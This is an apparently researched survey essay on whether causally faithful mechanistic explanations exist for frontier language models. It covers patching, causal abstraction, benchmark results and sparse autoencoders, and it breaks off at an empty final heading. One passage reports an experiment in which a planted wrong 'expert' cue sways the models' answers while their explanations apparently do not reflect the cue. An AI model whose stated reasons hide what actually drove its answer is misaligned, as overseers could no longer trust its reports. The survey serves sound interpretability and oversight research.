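# Do causally faithful mechanistic explanations exist for frontier AI models?

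## What counts as a causally faithful explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which internal steps make a neural network produce its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. In the paper's account, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses. Whether anyone has completed all three stages for the most capable AI models matters for safety, because developers who know which steps lead a model to a harmful answer can monitor and change those steps. If their explanation is convincing but mistaken, they will monitor the wrong steps.

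Mistaken explanations are easy to produce. People can often find a theme in the inputs that most strongly activate an arbitrary part of a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. Those methods therefore cannot be describing something the network learned. The 2026 paper concludes that an explanation needs an independent check that could refute it, and that seeming plausible to a reader does not count as one.

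Causal faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a model's internals. In one sense, every model already has a complete causal explanation, because anyone with the weights can calculate each number that leads to an output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) makes this point but adds that billions of multiplications give nobody any understanding. Researchers therefore want a simpler account that people can follow, and such an account can turn out to be a "just-so" story with no connection to the model's workings.

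### How a transformer computes

Today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer takes the vector at every token position and adds another vector to it. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study heavily, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position an activation.

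A layer has two main parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can include information about a name from the beginning. In a model that generates text from left to right, a head can use information only from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons computes a number from the residual stream and adds a corresponding vector back to the stream.

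After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives an output score, or logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph-long answer therefore takes a hundred or more runs, and an explanation of one token covers one of them.

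### Three ways to change a model's internals

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know where the answer comes from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this case to compare methods. The crudest is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component, or sets its activation to zero or an average value, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it doesn't, the component mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. Its activation may have carried the identity of the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that it concerns a location.

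Activation patching narrows down what information an activation carries. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the stored one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language. Patching can only locate information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of source prompt determines what the experiment tests.

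Patching also has the advantage of using values that the model actually produced on some input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages push a model too far from the states it normally reaches. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from one prompt may be incompatible with the context of another, and the combination can still be a state that no ordinary input would produce.

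In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector, such as one they associate with politeness, to an activation and observe how the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a successful result as evidence of a control handle. The vector may mix several concepts, or it may change the output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Steering can therefore show that a developer can make a model more polite without showing how the model produces polite text when it is not steered.

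### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

An activation is necessary for a behaviour if corrupting it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. Patching can test either property. Noising tests necessity by copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted run. The two tests often give different results.

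Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show how a component can pass a sufficiency test without being the whole mechanism. A circuit is a set of connected components that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the model runs on a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back. The neuron therefore passes the sufficiency test, and a researcher might mistake it for the whole mechanism, but its clean activation already contains the result of the head's work. Restoring only the head's activation does not bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. Only noising, which puts corrupted activations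 into the clean run, shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

The opposite failure occurs when either of two components is enough to produce an effect. If component C fires when either A or B does, corrupting A leaves B to trigger C, so A looks unnecessary even though it was active. GPT-2 Small, for example, relies on certain attention heads to supply the missing name when a sentence names two people and stops just as one hands something to the other. When researchers ablate those heads, other heads that had contributed little partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an ablation would show less than a third of the original component's contribution.

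An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour. The usual check is to corrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, turn the result into a ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would fit the corrupted prompt, and "nothing" stands for the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 with only the circuit intact, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. Papers on circuits usually call this number faithfulness. It is narrower than causal faithfulness, and a good score can mislead in at least two ways.

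Some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. It then performs the task better than the full model but describes that model less accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards performance and one that rewards closeness to the full model. Backup components can also make a score misleading. In the either-or case above, a circuit made up of A and C is sufficient to produce the behaviour when everything else is corrupted, so it scores a perfect 1. But the circuit is incomplete because it omits B, so it wrongly implies that ablating A in the intact model would stop the behaviour. B would take over instead.

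### Information that a model holds but does not use

Much evidence about what models "represent" comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to recover some fact from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a small network to prove that a probe can recover information the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and returns their sum. Its first hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number alone. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but changing that unit's value has no effect on the output. A researcher relying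 on the probe might well infer, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

To find out whether a network uses the intermediate sum, a researcher has to change that sum and observe the effect. The theory of causal abstraction makes this test precise by treating the explanation as a small causal model whose variables can be set. The researcher then checks whether setting a variable in the explanation has the same effect as setting the matching activation in the network.

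Suppose the proposed explanation is that a network computes (a+b)+c by forming S = a+b, storing S at some location, and then adding c. On the base input 1, 2, 3, both the explanation and the network give 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, S is 9. Setting S to 9 in the explanation while leaving c at 3 gives 12. In the network, the researcher copies the activation at the supposed location of S from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact predicted output. If the network returns 12, the location behaves like S on this pair of inputs. If it still returns 6, the network does not use the location this way, even if a probe can decode S from it. An output of 15, the full sum of the source input, would suggest that the location also carries c.

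One successful swap proves little, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network and the explanation give the same answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false values, so there are four possible inputs and 16 ordered pairs of them. The explanation has two internal variables, and testing each on every pair makes 32 swaps. The network and the explanation give different answers on six of these, so the explanation scores 26/32, or 81.25 percent, even though the network performs its task correctly on all four inputs.

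According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an explanation that scores 100 percent is an exact abstraction of the network on the inputs tested, and one that scores lower is approximate. The comparison can be numerical when a change in logits matters more than whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require the predicted change to be within a stated tolerance of the actual change. They also require that training has prepared the model for the altered state, so that the test does not merely measure how a broken model behaves.

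Swaps are much harder to pass than probes. Geiger and colleagues compared the two on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but swaps showed the model using that relation at only a few locations, and only for some of the examples.

Partial success is the normal outcome, and it is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 Small, a transformer they had fine-tuned until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They searched each layer's residual stream for a set of directions that behaved like each candidate variable. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 they could find only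 the total. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers did better than the same hypothesis about other pairs, but it was only partly accurate. The model seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

The explanation that the model adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly at every layer, but it could hardly fail because it posits no intermediate step. A high score therefore means little unless one knows how much internal structure the explanation posits. Pîslar and colleagues measure this as the share of inputs for which an explanation posits some internal structure, and they find that it trades off against accuracy. They also doubt that a score of, say, 70 percent can be clearly interpreted, because the explanation might be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. To address this, they let different explanations cover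 different inputs. On a small logic task, one such combination covered 88 percent of inputs with no failed swaps, while each explanation alone covered less than half.

Interventions need controls too. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, placed a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. In three open models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models draw on their internal record of the cue when they explain their choice afterwards. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly, and altering the activations along it shifted the explanation more than altering them along random directions of similar geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels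 reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the shift did not depend on which cue the model had seen. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established". The models might still use it by a route that the experiment did not test.

### Four strengths of claim

Researchers use the word "mechanism" for findings of very different reach. Four kinds of claim are worth keeping apart:

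- A variable claim holds that one internal variable matters. The evidence is that changing it alters the output as predicted, while a well-matched control does not.
- A path claim holds that one component affects the output by way of another. Testing it takes path patching, which changes what one component passes to a single other component and leaves all other connections alone.
- A single-prompt claim holds that the explanation accounts for the whole of a behaviour on one prompt.
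- A general claim holds that the explanation accounts for the behaviour across a stated range of inputs, including inputs that played no part in building it.

Ordinary patching cannot determine which path an effect takes through a model. If component A influences the output and component B lies between them, B may pass on A's signal, or A may act directly while B only amplifies the result. Patching A or B as a whole has the same effect in both cases.

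A claim about a single prompt requires more, because it also covers everything the explanation omits. Part of this requirement is captured by Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition, under which the named variables must together account for at least a stated share of the output and the researcher must report the remainder. Researchers use attribution graphs, which diagram how internal features influence one another on a single prompt, to try to support claims of this kind.

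The list is not a strict ranking. A swap experiment may show that a variable matters on all of a thousand inputs and still leave most of the computation on each one unexplained. A general claim needs support from several tests that agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a pattern in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even then, the evidence supports the claim only for the kinds of prompt that the researchers tried.

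Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the methods support. In a typical case, a paper uses a patching result to claim it has found "the circuit" for a behaviour, although the experiment did not rule out other circuits. The researchers attribute this to unsettled vocabulary and do not call the findings unreliable, but that distinction is of little help to someone who wants to rely on an explanation.

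### Which models researchers can open

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of a given study. In December 2026 the public frontier consists of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported a record score for Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmarks. A week later, Epoch AI found Astra roughly level with it. The three companies have not released the weights of these models. Every test described above requires reading and overwriting activations, which customers cannot do, so only the developers and the people they give access can run such tests on these models.

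Secrecy only partly explains why most studies with full access use small or old models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", put the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best closed ones. The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each intervention takes at least one more run of the model, and the number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs. In their BERT study, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs for each variable and location. They ran 154 sets of experiments at more than an hour each, on a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest. Methods that first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into features also need computation for that training.

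The main models in the *MIB* benchmark range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B, with 8 billion. Even within this range, an explanation of one model may not hold for another. Without extra training, GPT-2 Small answered none of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, while Llama answered 95 percent correctly, and Mueller and colleagues caution that the smaller model may rely on different kinds of mechanisms.

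## Why several explanations can fit one model, and tests with known answers

If a network is small enough, researchers can try every possible explanation of it and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks with a handful of neurons. In almost every network, more than one explanation passed, and often thousands did.

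### Counting explanations in a toy network

The main example is a network that computes XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The open question is which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, it combines to compute XOR, and which neurons act as those gates.

Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do, or they can start with an algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both. For the first approach, they ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 readings in total, an average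 of about 536 per circuit.

Starting from algorithms, they found 56 different formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. They tested two of these and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, including at least one for each formula. Most of these explanations contradict one another, since they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

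Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks.

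Méloux and colleagues could not exhaustively search a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so they examined only its last few layers. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Stricter tests remove some of this ambiguity. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about another toy network, describes several subcircuits that tied on sufficiency and necessity. The author then patched the rest of the network instead of the subcircuit, to see whether the behaviour could occur without the subcircuit and whether it depended on anything outside it. One set of neurons scored best on both tests, but several ways of connecting those neurons still tied.

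Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and used an automated search to extract 75 circuits. The circuits differed even when the researchers repeated the search on tokens of the same frequency.

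The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. For example, connections found only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Makou and colleagues think that the models contain redundant connections and that small differences in the inputs determine which ones the search keeps.

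Whether it matters that several explanations fit one model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to know roughly what a model computes may not care which of several redundant connections appears in the diagram. But it matters to a developer who wants to switch off a behaviour, because cutting the connections in one circuit may leave intact another that produces the same behaviour.

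### When any algorithm fits any network

In larger models, a variable is usually spread across many neurons. To swap its value, researchers first apply a map to the activations, such as a rotation to new axes, then swap the values along some of those axes and map the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

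The proof needs some further assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable, mainly that each layer's activations retain enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible output, some activation at each layer produces it. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a certain swap will produce 12. The activations identify the two inputs, so the map can send that combination to an activation that produces 12. The network then gives the predicted answer only because the map was built to make it do so.

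Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the two appear. With neural networks as maps, the algorithm achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so they could hardly have been using the algorithm. Rotations gave more believable results. Their interchange intervention accuracy came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

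However, the complicated maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that were not in their training data. A high score on familiar inputs can therefore reflect memorisation by the map.

In reply to the theorem, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that naive definitions of computation let almost any physical object implement almost any program. The paper accepts that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the output. But it denies that every such implementation explains anything, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

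Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the ability should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. A map tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect an explanation to carry over in this way. An explanation is more likely to carry over if researchers are restricted to simple maps, such as rotations, because later layers can plausibly use information in that form. The reply cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task.

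The restriction helps, but it does not rule out spurious explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tested a rule that no competent model of English follows: use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". Yet with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the supposed gender variable in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model shifted its preference between singular and plural verbs as the rule predicts.

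The method needs only two directions in the model's activations, one that separates masculine subjects from feminine ones and one that influences the verb. The map joins them, so a difference in gender moves the activation along the verb direction, even though the model never connects the two. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can create such features whenever the inputs are separated well enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

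They also found a way to detect parasite cases by comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. For a real feature, such as the grammatical number of the subject, the same direction does both. In the parasite cases, the two directions were at right angles.

### What a causal claim assumes

A swap that works as predicted is evidence for an explanation only if certain other things are true, for instance that the map has not created the effect. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, and they normally state them when they claim that one thing causes another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list assumptions that common methods leave untested:

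| Method | Usual evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes as predicted | The effect does not run through a path that is normally inactive, and the circuit leaves out no relevant path |
| Steering with a learned feature | The behaviour changes | The feature is one of the model's own basic units |
| Swaps with a learned map | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real correspondence and not a spurious one |
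| Probing followed by ablation | Removing the information changes the behaviour | The information sits in a small part of the model, and the ablation removes all of it |

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and list the assumptions behind it in the main text. Authors should test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

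To show the need for this, they examined ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so to some extent. The two papers that did not were about how validation scores can mislead.

The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person scored it. A follow-up with 30 papers and two scorers again found no dedicated section, but the scorers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text contains one. The follow-up therefore adds little on this point. The scorers also agreed only 57 percent of the time on how well the papers disclosed their assumptions. The audit is suggestive, but the case for disclosure rests mainly on examples in which an unstated assumption turned out to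 be false.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

One of the best-studied circuits in any language model shows how hard these assumptions are to satisfy. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads, called name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

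According to Lin and Liu, calling this the circuit for the task assumes that it includes every path the model uses, that patching does not activate other paths, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. Backup heads, which partly compensate for ablated name movers, cast doubt on the first two assumptions.

An invented example shows why testing one head at a time is misleading. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, head B adds 0.5, and B compensates for 70 percent of what is lost when A is ablated. Ablating A removes 3, but B's contribution rises by 2.1, so the logit difference falls by only 0.9. Ablating B alone lowers it by 0.5. Adding the two results suggests that the heads contribute 1.4 together, but ablating both would lower the logit difference by 3.5.

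Ablating heads in groups is the obvious remedy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, yet they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Even group ablations can be hard to interpret. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) used patching to pick the six most important heads for this task. Their separate effects added up to 61.4 percent of the logit difference, but ablating all six together removed only 22 percent. Mahale attributes the gap to backups. That may be right, but ablating six randomly chosen heads removed 28.8 percent, more than ablating the six selected by patching. The study used only 50 prompts and its results varied widely across them, so it is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the gap.

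A 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, cited by Makou and colleagues, found that a circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Mueller and colleagues showed that the ablation used to find a circuit matters too. They ran the same search method on GPT-2 Small with different replacement values and scored each set of circuits by its distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.03 with values from a contrasting prompt, 0.28 with average values, and 0.29 with values optimised to do as little damage as possible. Random circuits scored 0.75. All the scoring used contrasting prompts, which gave an advantage to circuits found with the same kind of prompt.

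Researchers also choose whether to keep only the connections that the search selected or every outgoing connection from the selected components. Many studies keep every outgoing connection. In the sequence-copying experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 0.85 points. The accuracy reported for a diagram with a few connections can therefore depend on many others that the diagram leaves out.

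A circuit can also do well on average but fail on particular inputs. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some ordinary sentences. They also cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into recurring families. The indirect-object circuit may therefore be a blend of several circuits that GPT-2 Small uses for different kinds of sentence.

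### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Researchers used to test new methods on whatever tasks and scores they preferred, which made it hard to tell whether the methods were improving. The MIB benchmark gives them a common set of tasks and scores. It has four tasks: completing indirect-object sentences, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school-level science questions. It uses five models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. To discourage memorisation, the private test for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

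MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers use the ranking to build circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1 percent of the connections, and average the results so that no method can win just because one size suits it.

Patching every connection separately is too slow for the larger models, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, improves the estimate by taking gradients at several points between the original prompt and a contrasting one. On Llama, its circuits were almost indistinguishable from the full model on indirect objects and arithmetic. The distance between circuit and model rounded to 0.00 on those tasks, compared with 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easier science questions and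 0.22 on the harder ones.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reported that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved on this method, either by combining the scores of several methods or by using EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower search.

The second track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then retrieves the letter at that position. The researchers use pairs of prompts that differ in both position and letter, so swapping the position should produce a different output from swapping the letter.

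The strongest method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the activations until swaps along a few of the new axes produce the predicted outputs. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without being told what to look for, did no better than individual neurons. These are the scores for Llama at the best layer, given as the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer:

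| Method | Answer position (easy science questions) | Answer letter (easy science questions) | Carried one (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 84 | 99 | 66 |
| Selected neurons | 82 | 100 | 64 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 67 | 94 | 60 |
| Swapping the whole activation | 72 | 100 | 46 |

The last row is the baseline, because swapping a whole activation requires no knowledge of where the variable is. It already achieves 100 percent for the answer letter, so a high score there is little evidence that a method has found the variable. DAS has a clear but moderate lead on the answer position, and a larger one when the results are averaged over all layers, at 74 percent against 47. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't show how it makes mistakes.

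In the addition column, the hypothesis is that the model adds the units, determines whether to carry a one, and adds any carried one to the tens. Llama gets nearly all of these sums right, but no method could reliably locate the carried one. This might mean that the model stores the carried one in a form that rotations cannot capture, or that it does not carry ones at all.

In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues tried the slightly more flexible map that had produced the false gender rule. This time the swaps worked much better. For example, when the model is given 27 + 64, a successful swap from a sum with nothing to carry makes it answer 81 instead of 91. Judging by swap accuracy alone, it would have looked as though they had found the missing variable.

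Further tests suggested otherwise. Ablating the two directions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while ablating random directions left it at about 99.1. The researchers acknowledge that backup mechanisms could hide a real contribution. But the same method could also make the presence or absence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, whereas carrying a one should change it by exactly ten. As in the gender example, the map had joined two unrelated directions.

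### A model with a known circuit

All these scores measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's behaviour. To find out whether it describes the right mechanism, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. MIB therefore includes a model trained to solve the indirect-object task with a specified circuit. Researchers can check whether a method ranks the connections in that circuit above the others. A method that always does so scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

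The best method, a variant of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs, which did best overall on the other models, scored 0.71. A method that performs no interventions and only measures how similar one component's output is to another's input also scored 0.71, although it did much worse in most of the other tests.

Patching each connection exactly, instead of estimating its effect, produced the most faithful indirect-object circuits of any method on GPT-2 Small, with a distance of 0.02. But on the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, so it may not predict what happens when several are missing at once.

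Replacement values from contrasting prompts had produced by far the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, but in the model with the known circuit, average values identified the right connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. This result comes from one artificial model, so it doesn't establish which method is best, but it does show that the methods whose circuits best reproduce one model's behaviour are not necessarily the best at finding the true connections in another.

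### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over to larger models. Tigges and colleagues, cited by Makou and colleagues, followed the indirect-object circuit through training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed much the same, even though the heads that carried it out changed. A researcher might therefore learn from a small model what kind of algorithm to look for in a larger one, but would still have to find the components that implement it.

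The ambiguity also appears in larger models. Méloux and colleagues concede that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why. The sequence-copying study found many interchangeable circuits in every model it examined, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters.

Larger models also make explanations harder to check. Exact patching was practical only for some of the smaller models in MIB, so researchers studying larger ones must rely on estimates they cannot check against exact values. The near-perfect circuits in Llama were for identifying indirect objects and doing two-digit arithmetic, tasks where researchers can easily write contrasting prompts with a single right answer. Circuits for school science questions were already less faithful, and those questions are far simpler than the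 work people now give to frontier models.

A method that cannot recover a known circuit in a small model is hard to trust on a large one. Success on the small model is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a large one, because the larger model may have more backup components and use different algorithms for different inputs, and no one has a known circuit to check the result against.

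## Sparse feature dictionaries and how well they match the model

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and neurons, which are components of the model's architecture. These components don't necessarily correspond to concepts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can identify a neuron as part of a circuit without knowing what it contributed.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain why a single neuron can respond to many concepts. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. On this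 view, an activation is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, and a neuron responds to many concepts because many directions overlap with it.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover these directions. An SAE is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

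### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which adds up their directions:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z holds one coefficient per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are learned constants. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest scores, and in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps each score that exceeds a learned threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the basic JumpReLU loss as

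loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero coefficients)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. Older SAEs use an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the coefficients instead of their number.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4.5), and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no constants, the scores are 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. With a threshold of 5, only the last feature stays active, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29. The other two features together would reproduce the activation exactly, but the loss would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so training favours the simpler description even though it is slightly wrong.

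The direction (0.6, 0.8) might be a concept that the model uses, or a mixture of two separate concepts that often occur together. The loss is the same in both cases.

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its loss compares x̂ with that output instead of with x. This helps researchers trace circuits because, if they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear and they can calculate its strength from the weights. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, extends the idea to the whole model.

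### Which models have public dictionaries

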